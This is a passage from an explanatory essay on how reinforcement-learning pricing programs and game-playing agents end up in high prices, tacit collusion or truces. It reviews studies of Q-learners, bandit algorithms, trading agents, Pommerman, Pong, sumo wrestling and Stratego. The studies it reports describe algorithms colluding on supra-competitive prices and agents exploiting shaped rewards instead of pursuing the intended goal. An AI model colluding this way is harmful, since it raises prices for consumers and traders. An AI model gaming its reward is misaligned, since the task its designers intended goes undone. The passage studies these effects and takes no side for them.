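The researchers gave these programs a starting estimate of what each price would earn, set between 10 and 20, which is more than the 8 a monopolist could earn. This method, called *optimistic initialization*, made the programs explore without ever choosing a price at random. A program charges the price with the highest estimate, earns less than that, lowers the estimate, and moves on to another price. It tries every price early on and stops exploring once one price earns more than the estimates for all the others.

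Each seller tests its prices against a rival whose own price keeps changing. A seller that isn't the cheaper one in a round earns nothing, and at a learning rate of 0.1 its estimate for the price it charged drops by a tenth. An estimate that starts at 15 falls to 3.43 after 14 such rounds.

Suppose both sellers happen to charge 8.89, the price at which one of the runs ended. They split the market and earn 3.445 each. If every other estimate has already fallen below 3.445, both will stay at 8.89 for good. A seller that cut its price to 8.79 would earn 6.79, but its estimate for 8.79 is low because it comes from rounds in which the rival charged even less. In this run, the sellers matched prices 22 times before settling after 1,645 rounds.

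This probably also explains why the final prices were so high. Two sellers that match at a high price earn a lot, so the match can last even while many other estimates are still fairly large, whereas a match at a low price can last only after nearly all the other estimates have fallen. Prices did tend to rise during training, away from the Nash price.

Random exploration lowered these prices only a little in a longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), where Asker, Fershtman and Pakes let the programs experiment at random for twice as long as they had originally taken to settle. Adding sellers lowered prices more, and with five sellers the programs showed little tendency to settle above the competitive level.

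### Learning only from the price charged

The bad estimates persist because a program revises only the estimate for the price it has just charged. Asker and colleagues checked this by having the programs also calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. All 100 runs then reached a price of 2.13, after about 105 rounds. A much cruder version, which assumed only that customers buy less at higher prices, also brought the median price down to 2.13, but the highest run still ended at 3.84.

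Updating one estimate at a time can keep prices high even without optimistic starting values. Suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price, with the same payoffs as in the prisoner's dilemma above. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The programs have no memory and ignore the future, so the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the profit just earned.

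Both sellers have been charging the high price, which they estimate is worth 3.00, compared with 2.90 for the low price. In round 1, seller A tries the low price as a random experiment. After that, neither seller experiments, and each charges whichever price has the higher estimate. The table gives the estimates after each round.

| Round | A charges | B charges | A's estimate, high | A's estimate, low | B's estimate, high | B's estimate, low |
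|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3.000 | 2.900 | 3.000 | 2.900 |
| 1 | Low | High | 3.000 | 3.110 | 2.700 | 2.900 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 3.000 | 2.899 | 2.700 | 2.710 |
| 3 | High | Low | 2.700 | 2.899 | 2.700 | 2.939 |
| 4 | Low | Low | 2.700 | 2.709 | 2.700 | 2.745 |
| 5 | Low | Low | 2.700 | 2.538 | 2.700 | 2.571 |
| 6 | High | High | 2.730 | 2.538 | 2.730 | 2.571 |

In round 1, A earns 5, and its estimate for the low price rises to $0.9 \times 2.90 + 0.1 \times 5 = 3.11$. B earns nothing, and its estimate for the high price falls to 2.70. Both now prefer the low price. But when both charge it, each earns only 1, so their estimates for the low price fall quickly. Their estimates for the high price don't change, because neither seller is charging it. After round 5, both sellers prefer the high price again and go back to it.

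The sellers return to the high price because of the 2.70 estimate, which is out of date. It mostly reflects what the high price earned when the other seller was charging it too. Against a rival charging the low price, as in rounds 4 and 5, the high price would have earned nothing. The low price is better whatever the other seller does, since it earns 5 instead of 3 against the high price and 1 instead of 0 against the low price.

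A program that updated both estimates in every round would detect this. The low price would come out ahead by either 2 or 1 each round, shifting the estimates in its favor. The gap between the estimates starts at 0.10 in favor of the high price. After round 1, it would favor the low price by 0.11 for A and 0.01 for B, and neither seller would ever return to the high price.

### When both learners are wrong together

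In the example, the two sellers gave up the low price in the same round, although neither could see what the other was charging. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this *spontaneous coupling*. The sellers experiment independently, but each one's profit depends on both prices, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. Each seller then charges the high price mostly when the other does too, and the low price mostly when the other charges the low price. As a result, it compares a profit of 3 with a profit of 1, instead of with the 5 it would earn by undercutting the other seller.

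Returning to the high price works only if both sellers do it at about the same time. If A had raised its price alone in round 6, it would have earned nothing, its estimate for the high price would have fallen to 2.43, and it would have gone back to the low price immediately.

Banchio and Mantegazza analyzed such learners by replacing their jumpy estimates with a smooth path in continuous time. With rare but constant exploration, the learners can cycle between cooperation and joint defection, spending most of their time cooperating. The cycle depends on how fast a program learns about each action relative to the others. It revises its estimate for the action it currently rates highest nearly every round, but revises the other estimates only when it experiments. If it experiments more often, it corrects the neglected estimates sooner and the cycle disappears. Banchio and Mantegazza also prove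 that programs that learn about all actions equally fast avoid the trap and end up playing only *undominated* strategies, which excludes any action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do.

Coupling slightly blurs the line between learning failure and enforcement. After A's experiment in round 1, B started charging the low price, and A lost money as a result. B's own losses changed its behavior much as a rule about A's prices would have, even though B couldn't see those prices. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) describes this as a reactive commitment to cooperation. In its model, two firms choose how much their memoryless Q-learners will explore and then leave them to play. In every equilibrium, both firms earn more than at the one-round Nash equilibrium. Their learners also explore more than would be best for the firms jointly,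 because the learner that explores more can undercut a partner that is still cooperating.

So a firm can't keep exploiting a program that is still learning. But if we froze both policies after round 6, the rival would stop reacting, and A could charge the low price every round and earn 5. That is why A's restraint counts as a learning failure, even if cheating is less attractive than it looks while the rival is still learning.

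### Price experiments that line up

The simplest pricing programs are *bandit algorithms*, named after slot machines. They choose repeatedly among a few options and learn only from their own payoffs. One popular kind, the upper confidence bound or UCB algorithm, gives a bonus to prices it hasn't tried much. In its textbook form, it charges the price with the highest value of

$$\bar{\pi}_p + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_p}}$$

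where $\bar{\pi}_p$ is the average profit the price $p$ has earned so far, $n_p$ is the number of times the program has charged it, and $t$ is the round. Nothing in this rule is random. If two identical sellers use it and start in the same way, they will charge the same price in every round, experiments included. Neither ever finds out what undercutting would earn.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, found that sellers using a version of UCB can end up in this position without any built-in coordination. When price experiments give a clear signal, the two sellers' experiments become correlated and long-run prices end up above the competitive level. When profits are noisy enough, the sellers' experiences diverge and long-run prices are consistent with the Nash equilibrium.

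*The Illusion of Collusion* uses the term *synchronicity* for how often, when one seller picks a given price, the other picks it too. With the payoffs above and a matching rate of $s$ for both prices, the high price earns $3s$ on average and the low price earns $s + 5(1-s)$, or $5 - 4s$. The high price looks better once $s$ exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent. If the sellers chose independently and picked each price half the time, they would match half the time, and the low price would earn twice as much as the high one.

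The paper's main results follow from this. Two identical bandit algorithms with no randomness always end up at the high price. If both start by choosing randomly but do so less and less over time, they sometimes end up there. If both keep experimenting at a constant rate, in the long run they never do. But a program that experiments forever keeps losing profit on experiments it no longer needs, while the other two kinds are close to optimal for a seller without competitors. A firm that evaluates its software without considering rivals therefore has a reason to pick one of the two kinds that can end up at the high price.

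The result for constant exploration seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose learners also experiment at a constant rate but cooperate most of the time. The results probably differ because the bandits average over their whole history, whereas a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 puts about 65 percent of the weight on the last ten updates. A short price war is therefore enough to erase what the Q-learner learned from an experiment.

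Lining up is fairly easy to disrupt. Bichler and colleagues tested four common bandit algorithms in markets with three kinds of demand, and only UCB led to high prices. The effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly reached the Nash level, even if one of the algorithms was UCB. The problem is therefore less worrying in markets where firms choose their software independently than in markets where they all buy it from the same vendor.

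Learning can also fail and raise prices when sellers use the wrong model of demand. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines sellers that fit a demand model to their data and then charge the price that is optimal under that model. If the model is wrong in certain ways, prices rise above the competitive level without any threats, and without the correlated experiments or other links between sellers that earlier results of this kind needed.

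### Good trades that look bad

Noise keeps sellers' experiments from lining up, but it can cause a different failure. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators who know what an asset is worth. Their trades push the price toward the true value, which leaves less profit for all of them. They earn more as a group by trading cautiously, but each would gain by trading more aggressively. The speculators were Q-learners that remembered one round of prices and asset values.

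Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Because of their orders, a speculator's profit depends partly on luck, especially for large trades. In an invented example, an aggressive trade earns 50 or loses 30 with equal probability, averaging 10, while a cautious trade always earns 8. A program with accurate estimates and a learning rate of 0.1 makes the aggressive trade and loses 30. Its estimate for that trade drops from 10 to 6, below the 8 for the cautious trade, so it switches. The estimate stays at 6 until the program happens to experiment with the aggressive trade again.

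If the trade had earned 50 instead, the estimate would have risen to 14. The program would have kept making the trade, and later results would have pulled the estimate back toward 10. The program therefore corrects its estimate after good luck but not after bad luck, when it stops making the trade. Most aggressive trades eventually have a bad run. Dou and colleagues call this *over-pruning bias*. When all the speculators drop their aggressive trades, they all earn more than they would under competition.

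If the program forgot more slowly, with a learning rate of 0.01, the same loss would lower its estimate only to 9.6, and it would keep making the aggressive trade. In the simulations, profits were higher when the programs forgot faster, while the amount of exploration made little difference.

The same programs learned to enforce cooperation in other market conditions. When there was little noise, and prices didn't track the asset's value closely, a large price movement set off a return to aggressive trading. Economists have known this kind of price trigger since a 1984 paper by Edward Green and Robert Porter. Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational speculators can't sustain collusion with price triggers if noise is high or prices are efficient. The extra profits there must have some other source. The two kinds of collusion also respond differently to changes in the market:

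| | Price triggers | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | More collusion | Less collusion |
| More patient speculators | More collusion | Little change |
| Who mainly loses | Investors who trade without regard to information | Noise traders |

This is some of the best evidence that one learning method can produce both enforcement and failure, because little besides the market differed between the two cases. However, all the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, which makes both kinds of collusion more likely.

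### Taking away memory and patience

Punishment can't work without memory and patience, so Calvano and colleagues removed each as a control in their 2023 experiment. They used the market described earlier, with identical products and a unit cost of 1, and compared optimistic starting values with random exploration in 1,000 runs for each setting.

The programs without memory kept prices high when they explored through optimistic initialization, but priced close to cost when they explored at random. With 100 permitted prices instead of 15, the randomly exploring programs ended up pricing almost exactly at cost.

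The researchers then gave the programs one round of memory and varied the discount factor. Optimistic programs kept prices high even when they put almost no weight on the future. The randomly exploring programs did so only when they were patient enough, and then earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit. When the researchers forced a price cut, the patient, randomly exploring programs retaliated, but the optimistic programs that had no memory or no patience didn't.

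So the high prices that disappeared without memory or patience were those of the randomly exploring programs, as one would expect if the prices were enforced. Varying patience is the more convincing of the two controls. Removing memory makes punishment impossible, but it also makes learning much easier, because the program has 15 entries to fill in instead of 3,375. Each program in this experiment made about 2,500 random choices, so one without memory tried each price roughly 170 times. It could easily learn correctly where a program with memory would fail.

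Random exploration doesn't guarantee successful learning either. Banchio and Mantegazza's learners still fall into cycles if they explore at random too rarely. Calvano and colleagues found that in programs with optimistic starting values, prices came closer to cost as they added more random exploration. Asker and colleagues saw a smaller improvement in their market, where random exploration lasted only a limited time.

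Both causes can also contribute to the same high price. In their longer paper, Asker and colleagues gave programs memory and patience and let them update every price in every round. Prices still ended up above the Nash level, though well below those of programs that updated one price at a time. Part of the remaining increase came from behavior that resembled a trigger strategy, but a comparison with programs that couldn't react to past prices suggests that a significant part didn't depend on punishment.

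### Locked in by the order of events

The controls say little about a program that has both memory and patience but never tried the right price cut. *Learning to Charge More* examines this possibility mathematically. Suppose exploration has ended and both firms charged 1.775 in the last round. If 1.775 has the highest entry in that situation, each firm charges it again, the situation repeats, and the update simplifies to

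$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\left[\pi - (1-\delta)\,Q\right]$$

In the test market, this moves the entry toward its true value of 6.44. The other entries for that situation no longer change. If the entry for 1.775 is 6.30 when exploration ends and the entry for a cut to 1.60 is 6.20, the firm will never make the cut, whatever the cut would really earn. The high price is then an *absorbing state*, meaning the firms can't leave it once they reach it.

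The paper proves that Q-learners reach such a state with positive probability, even if all their entries start at zero. The proof follows a single path on which every firm happens to charge the high price in every round of exploration, so none of them learns what undercutting would earn. This path is extremely unlikely. With two firms and fifteen prices, a crude lower bound on its probability over ten rounds of exploration is $(1/225)^{10}$, or about 3 in $10^{24}$. Many other paths must lead to the same state, but the theorem doesn't show that lock-in is common.

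The argument works for any price that earns a profit, so firms can lock in the competitive price in the same way. Which price they get depends on the order in which they happened to try prices. In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild showed that even a monopolist that experiments optimally may settle on the wrong price.

The lock-in also doesn't depend on what the rest of the table contains. *Learning to Charge More* gives conditions under which the other entries amount to a grim trigger, and others under which they contain no punishment. The two strategies look identical on the settled path. The grim trigger is a subgame perfect equilibrium if the firms are patient enough, but the strategy without punishment is generally not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by undercutting.

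### When sellers move at different times

Most of these simulations have both sellers set their prices at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues instead had each seller update its price at random times, and varied the probability $q$ that both update together. The sellers update independently at $q = 0$ and always update together at $q = 1$.

Collusion between memoryless programs disappeared at low values of $q$. This fits the example above, in which a return to the high price fails if only one seller raises its price. Programs that reacted to the other seller's average price since their own last update also colluded only at high values of $q$. But programs that could see the other seller's current price colluded at any value of $q$, and their reactions to price cuts became less like those of untrained programs. Klein's turn-taking sellers could also see the current price, and they too had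 learned to punish price cuts.

Separate timing therefore seems to remove one kind of learning failure with little effect on enforcement, provided the sellers can see each other's prices. Conjeaud and colleagues connect this with a Western Australian rule that has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, since 2001. Most researchers have found evidence of higher prices and tacit collusion there. Germany publishes petrol prices but doesn't require stations to change them together, and competition improved. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the Australian rule took effect long before pricing algorithms became widely available to petrol stations, around 2017 in Germany.

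### Do stronger learners still fail?

If high prices come from poor learning, better learning should lower them. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) tested this in two ways. The first was to vary how much Q-learners with one round of memory explored in a market where firms choose quantities. The final exploration rate was 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, and the programs cooperated less the more they explored. One explanation, from a simplified model, is that if exploration fades too fast, programs that have come to rate cooperation above competition never get the experience that would correct them.

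A fall in cooperation at a 10 percent exploration rate is weaker evidence of failed learning than it seems, because exploration can also disrupt real enforcement. Meylahn and Schäfer's formula implies that the more two players explore, the more patient they have to be for win-stay, lose-shift to be the more stable rule.

The second test used three other learning methods, including an actor-critic method with neural networks, and cooperation largely disappeared. The actor-critic programs consistently earned more than the Q-learners they played against, so a firm using Q-learning would do better to switch to actor-critic. Abada and colleagues conclude that if firms stick with a simple program when better ones are available, the choice may itself be a sign of tacit collusion.

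Dou and colleagues, by contrast, think firms are unlikely to switch, because if one speculator adopted a better algorithm, the others would have to follow, and in the end hardly anyone would make a profit. But this repeated-game argument replaces a failure of the programs with enforced cooperation among the people who choose them. It works only if those people foresee the race and can tell when a rival has upgraded. A better algorithm also needn't be more complicated. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, report that a seller facing a reinforcement learner often earns more with a simple rule, such as undercutting the lowest price, than with reinforcement learning.

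Studies of other neural-network learners have found a different outcome from Abada and colleagues. In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024) trained groups of three and five sellers with two standard methods, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimization (PPO). The competitive benchmark price was 1.01 and the monopoly benchmark was 1.50, and average prices ended up above both. Hiding the other sellers' prices made no significant difference.

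The competitive benchmark, however, applies only when all customers buy from the cheapest seller. In the loosest of the three demand settings, customers spread themselves across the sellers, and the paper's profit formula gives three sellers a one-round Nash price of 1.60. Some of the high prices may therefore be ordinary competition. Those in the strictest setting need another explanation, which is unlikely to be retaliation if prices stay high even when sellers can't see what the others charge.

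Other neural-network learners seem to learn strategies that keep prices high. Friedrich and co-authors (2025) found collusion in simulated markets for goods that have a fixed stock and must be sold by a deadline, such as airline tickets. Frick's actor-critic programs, described above, learned effective punishments in only a minority of cases, but in the rest they had little to gain by undercutting.

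*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) provides the clearest case of enforcement. Two PPO agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods. Every sale lowers the price for both, so each agent has an incentive to sell before the other does. In all ten trained pairs, both agents sold more slowly at first than in the Nash equilibrium, and both had lower costs.

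Koulouris and Campajola checked whether the agents had explored too little. During training, the agents had tried selling both more and less than the Nash quantity at every step where they had a choice, and their joint costs had repeatedly come close to the Nash level. To find a deviation worth making, the researchers trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average selling schedule, and it learned to do better than the schedule did against itself. When they forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of this improved plan, its partner responded by selling faster over the next four periods, which cost the deviating agent more than it had gained. This happened in every pair, whichever agent deviated.

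The simulated market had almost no random price movement, so an agent could infer its partner's sales from the price. Based on Dou and colleagues' account, one would expect enforcement in such a market rather than over-pruning. However, the experiment tested only one deviation, and another might have been profitable.

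## Stalemates and truces in games

In 2013, a story spread online that computer-controlled players, or "bots", had stopped fighting in *Quake III Arena*, a 1999 shooter in which players hunt each other through small maps. According to an anonymous post on the message board 4chan, someone had set 16 bots against each other on a server in about 2007, forgotten them, and found them all standing still four years later. HuffPost UK's *'Quake 3 Arena' Bots Evolve World Peace After Four-Year War* repeated the post's claims that each bot had built up a 512-megabyte file of learned tactics and that they all turned to watch when the owner joined the game. When the owner fired a shot, the bots reportedly ran for the nearest weapons and attacked, and the server crashed.

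The post was a joke, as HuffPost UK later admitted at the top of its article. If it had been true, the reaction to the shot would have been the most interesting part, because it looks like enforced cooperation. Crookes (2013), in *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world peace?*, asked Graeme Devine, who designed the game, whether bots could end up standing around. Devine thought they could, but probably because of rounding errors, which grow as a program's numbers get larger and might have left the bots unable to see.

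The Quake III Arena bots almost certainly couldn't have learned to make peace. *The Quake III Arena Bot* (van Waveren, 2001), a thesis by their programmer, describes a network of routines, including one called "Battle Fight" written in ordinary C code. The bots choose between items and weapons by fuzzy logic, which uses graded preferences instead of yes-or-no rules, and they don't need to learn their way around a map during play. The thesis has a section on genetic selection, which breeds better settings over many generations, but it belongs to the chapter on preferences. Better settings might make a bot more likely to choose a rocket launcher, but they wouldn't give it a new routine for keeping the peace. A bot like this also has little use for half a gigabyte of tactics.

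Agents that learn successfully also sometimes stop fighting. Whether they have a good reason to stop depends first on how the game rewards them.

### When a truce can pay

Many of the games researchers use are two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' results always add up to 0, so a truce can't make both players better off.

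Threats can't sustain a truce in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose player A has a move that would take 5 points from player B, but saves it to punish B for attacking. The same move would earn A 5 points, so A loses out by waiting. If A can make the move only because B's attack leaves B exposed, then the attack is simply a bad move, and B is right to avoid it.

So if two agents keep drawing a zero-sum game, either both are defending too well to be beaten, or at least one of them is missing a chance to win. Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's average result when the players use strategies $x$ and $y$. Their best-response gains are

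$$g_1 = \max_{x'} u(x',y) - u(x,y), \qquad g_2 = u(x,y) - \min_{y'} u(x,y')$$

A draw is a Nash equilibrium if neither agent could gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays fixed. If either agent could gain, the draw is a learning failure. If one side could force a win from the start, a lasting draw is always a failure by that side.

Other games give players more reason to call a truce. If two equally good players each win half of their fights, fighting earns them the average of a win and a loss, so they do better with a truce if a draw is worth more than that. This can happen when losing is especially bad, for example because an agent's reward depends on staying alive.

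Designers can also discourage draws. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained agents with simulated bodies to wrestle in a sumo ring. The winner got 1,000 points and the loser got −1,000, but after a draw both got −1,000.

| Scoring | Win | Draw | Loss | Average from fighting | What each player gains from a truce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
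| Zero-sum game | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Costly defeat | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Football league | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Simulated sumo | 1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

Even when a truce benefits both players, one might do better by breaking it. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −3, a player who attacks first and wins with probability $q$ has an expected score of $q - 3(1-q)$, or $4q - 3$. This is better than a draw only if $q$ is above 0.75, so two capable fighters could stay at peace because a surprise attack is too risky. In the sumo game, any chance of winning makes an attack better than a draw, so competent agents have no reason to keep a truce. An agent that can no longer win also has no reason to hold out for a draw.

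In a game with three or more players, two can gain from a truce even if the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose the last survivor of three equal players gets 2 and the others get −1 each. If everyone fights everyone, each player averages 0. If two of them leave each other alone until the third is out, they average 0.5 each, and the third gets −1.

### Training a challenger

To find out why two agents keep drawing, researchers can freeze one of them and train a new opponent against it. The new opponent needs the same rewards as the agent it replaces, because different rewards would make it a different game.

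In a two-player zero-sum game, if a challenger does better against the frozen agent than the agent it replaced, the draws were a learning failure. In games where both sides can benefit from a truce, the frozen agent's reaction also matters. If the challenger gains by attacking, nothing was enforcing the truce. If the frozen agent fights back and the attacks lose more than they gain, it becomes more likely that the threat of retaliation was enforcing the truce.

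A challenger's failure to find a way to win is weaker evidence. Researchers can calculate the best reply exactly for a small pricing table, but in large games they depend on what the challenger finds. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes the best reply as intractable to estimate during training in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. A challenger's gain is therefore only a lower limit on what an ideal opponent could gain. The challenger may also fail for the same reason as the agents it is testing.

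### Why Pommerman agents stop using bombs

This can happen in Pommerman. Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) introduced the game in *Pommerman* as a research version of the console game *Bomberman*. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, with walls between them. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stay put or place a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps later and destroys wooden walls and any agent within reach, including the one that placed it. Agents have no other weapon, so one that never places a bomb can't attack.

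In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated how dangerous bombs are to an agent that explores at random. After placing its only bomb, the agent has five possible actions at each of the next nine steps, so there are $5^9$ (1,953,125) possible sequences. On a typical starting board, between 38 and 46 percent of these sequences leave the agent caught in its own bomb's blast. On an empty board the figure is 16 percent, but in the worst case, a long corridor, only one sequence is safe.

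An agent may have to place about eight bombs to clear a path to its opponents. If each bomb had a 40 percent chance of killing the agent, its chance of surviving all eight would be $0.6^8$, or 1.7 percent.

Consider a game between two agents where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Let $x$ be the chance that an agent kills itself after placing a bomb, and $w$ its chance of winning if it survives. If its opponent is passive and the game otherwise ends in a draw, placing a bomb is worth

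$$-x + (1-x)\,w$$

For a beginner with $x = 0.4$ and $w = 0.05$, this comes to −0.37, while never placing a bomb is worth 0. For an expert with $x = 0.02$ and $w = 0.6$, it comes to 0.57. If winning takes eight bombs, then even if surviving all eight guaranteed a win, placing them would be worth only $2(1-x)^8 - 1$, or about −0.97 for the beginner. This would beat a draw only if the risk per bomb fell below about 8 percent.

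Placing a bomb is a bad idea for an agent that moves at random afterwards, so the beginner judges bombs correctly, whereas the pricing programs misjudged price cuts. The beginner has failed to learn to take cover after placing a bomb, and it can learn this only by placing more bombs.

Early wins push an agent further towards doing nothing. While its opponent is still exploring, the opponent will often blow itself up, and the agent is rewarded for the win regardless of what it was doing. Gao and colleagues call such rewards deceptive. Once both agents have stopped using bombs, these wins stop and the game runs until the time limit, which was 800 steps in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Resnick and colleagues warn that agents can get stuck like this, and Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*, say that they commonly do.

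Some draws in Pommerman have a different cause. The game comes with a rule-based player, SimpleAgent, which places bombs near its enemies and avoids blasts well. When four SimpleAgents play each other, each wins about 20 percent of games, so roughly a fifth of games have no winner. From the scores alone, these draws would look the same as draws between agents that never attack.

Gao and colleagues ran something close to a challenger test when they trained agents with PPO against opponents that always stood still. The agents got small extra rewards for blasting walls and a larger one for killing an opponent, but after five days of training they had still never won. Retaliation can't explain this, since the opponents never did anything. A researcher who relied on these challengers might have wrongly concluded that standing still was an unbeatable defense.

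The researchers then added a module that ruled out any action certain to lead to the agent's death. With it, the agents learned to beat the stationary opponents. They also won 70 percent of team games and about 42 percent of games against three SimpleAgents, where a player only as strong as its opponents would win at most 25 percent. So poor exploration had kept the agents from learning, and a useful challenger has to explore better than the agents it is testing.

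Kartal and colleagues got a similar improvement in a two-player version by giving learners an example to imitate. One of 24 parallel copies of the program chose its moves by a short look-ahead search, and the network they all shared learned partly from those moves. This agent learned faster than the standard version against both stationary and rule-based opponents. A weaker search, with 75 simulated games per move, worked better than one with 150, probably because it was quicker and so produced more examples early in training.

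### Peace that comes from the rewards

Agents may also stop trying to beat each other because they gain nothing by it. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained pairs of agents to play the video game *Pong*, in which each player moves a paddle to hit a ball back. Under the usual scoring, a player that got the ball past its opponent received 1 and the opponent −1. Agents trained with this scoring hit the ball about 7 times per point.

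In another version, both agents received −1 whenever either missed. The average rally then grew to about 655 hits. Rally length varied a lot because the agents only sometimes found their best arrangement, in which both stayed at the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across.

Two excellent competitors could also produce a rally of that length. A challenger trained to score points might well beat one of the cooperative agents, but this wouldn't show that the agent had made a mistake. Under the cooperative agents' rewards, both players lose a point when either gets the ball past the other, so neither has a reason to try.

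The cooperative agents also avoided restarting the game after a miss. Competitive agents took about 114 frames to serve, but cooperative ones took about 393, roughly as long as a restart would take through random button presses alone. Refusing to serve was sensible for these agents because they could only lose points by playing on.

Tampuu and colleagues also tried rewards between fully competitive and fully cooperative, and here the agents seem to have missed a useful truce. When a player gained 0.5 for scoring and still lost 1 for missing, two equal players would lose an average of 0.25 each per point, so both would be better off if nobody served. Yet the agents served after about 148 frames and hit the ball about 7 times per point, much like fully competitive ones.

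Serving would still make sense if the server won more than two thirds of the points. But the agents may also have been too optimistic. Under the usual scoring, they expected future rewards of around 0.5 in most situations, although two equally matched players should expect about 0. So poor estimates can lead agents to keep competing as well as to stop.

The sumo agents show how a reward meant to help learning can produce a truce. Agents that move at random hardly ever win a wrestling match, so Bansal and colleagues first rewarded them for standing up and staying near the center of the ring. This reward normally faded out after the first 10 to 15 percent of training. When the researchers kept it throughout, the agents learned only to stand and move towards the center, and they lost clearly to agents trained the normal way. They may have done quite well by the rewards they received, but they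 had failed as wrestlers.

### A strong player that draws winning games

In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Perolat and colleagues trained their agent, DeepNash, entirely by self-play, using a method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on an online platform, where it rose to third place. A game counted as a draw after 2,000 moves, or after 200 moves in a row without an attack.

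Despite its strength, DeepNash often moved a piece back and forth between two squares, repeatedly threatening the same weaker piece. Against people, it drew some games it could have won. One reason may be that Perolat and colleagues' formula for a position's value has no discount factor, so the agent loses nothing by waiting until the limit gets close.

The researchers made two changes without retraining the agent. They restricted repeated threats, and they added a setting called "eagerness". One of the agent's inputs is $r$, the fraction of the 200-move limit that has passed since the last attack. The eagerness setting replaces it with

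$$r' = 1 - (1-r)^{2}$$

After 100 quiet moves, $r$ is 0.5 but the agent receives 0.75, as if 150 moves had passed. The higher value can help only if the agent has already learned to play more aggressively when a draw is near. DeepNash therefore had a different problem from the Pommerman agents, which hadn't learned how to attack.

A long series of harmless moves in Stratego can also be a form of attack. DeepNash's policy originally gave small probabilities to terrible moves, and an opponent could make harmless moves until DeepNash played one. If the chance of a blunder were 0.1 percent per move, the agent would have a 63 percent chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 moves. Perolat and colleagues therefore removed moves with a probability below 3 percent.

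### Peaceful apple gatherers

It is harder to say why the agents in a DeepMind experiment left each other alone. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had two agents collect apples that regrew after a delay. Each apple gave a reward of 1. The agents could also fire beams at each other, and two hits removed the target from the game for a time. Hitting the other agent earned no reward in itself.

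The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when a hit kept an agent out of play for longer. They fired less when apples were plentiful, which *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's blog post about the experiment, describes as peaceful coexistence.

A simplified calculation shows why agents might stop attacking each other when apples are plentiful. Suppose an agent can collect at most 0.2 apples per step, and that removing the other agent takes 10 steps and keeps it away for 25. If 0.5 apples grow back per step, both agents are already collecting as fast as they can, so an attacker gives up 2 apples and gains nothing. If only 0.1 apples grow back per step, each agent normally gets 0.05. An attacker then gives up only half an apple, and collects an extra 1.25 apples during the 25 steps when it has the whole supply to itself.

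On this account, the agents had no real conflict of interest when apples were plentiful. But some may also have been bad at aiming. Business Standard's *Google just found the question it can't answer* quotes the researchers' finding that agents with larger neural networks fired more often however scarce the apples were. According to IoT World Today's *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate*, the researchers suspected that simpler agents had trouble mastering the beam. In a second game, where agents hunted prey together, cooperation was the harder skill, and the more advanced agents cooperated more. Leibo and colleagues also noticed that when further training changed how often the apple gatherers fired, it nearly always made them fire more.

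The researchers then matched agents that had learned to be peaceful with agents that had learned to be aggressive. The scores formed a prisoner's dilemma, so an aggressive agent scored higher against a peaceful opponent than another peaceful agent would. This resembles a challenger test, but the aggressive agents had learned in harsher conditions. Testing whether peace was a mistake where apples were plentiful would require training a challenger with a large network in those conditions, against a frozen peaceful agent, and checking whether it collected more apples by firing.

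### When draws stop the learning

If two agents draw every game, they may never find out whether they could have won. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in language models that learn by playing two-player zero-sum text games against themselves. After a game with result $R$, which is 0 for a draw, the training method makes each move the model chose more or less likely in proportion to $R - b$, where $b$ is an estimate of the expected result.

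Suppose a model attacks with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.7, every game ends in a draw, and $b$ is 0.2. After an attack, the update lowers the log-odds of attacking by $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$. After waiting, it raises them by $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. The average change is $-0.3 \times 0.14 + 0.7 \times 0.06 = 0$. The model keeps making small random adjustments but learns nothing about which move is better.

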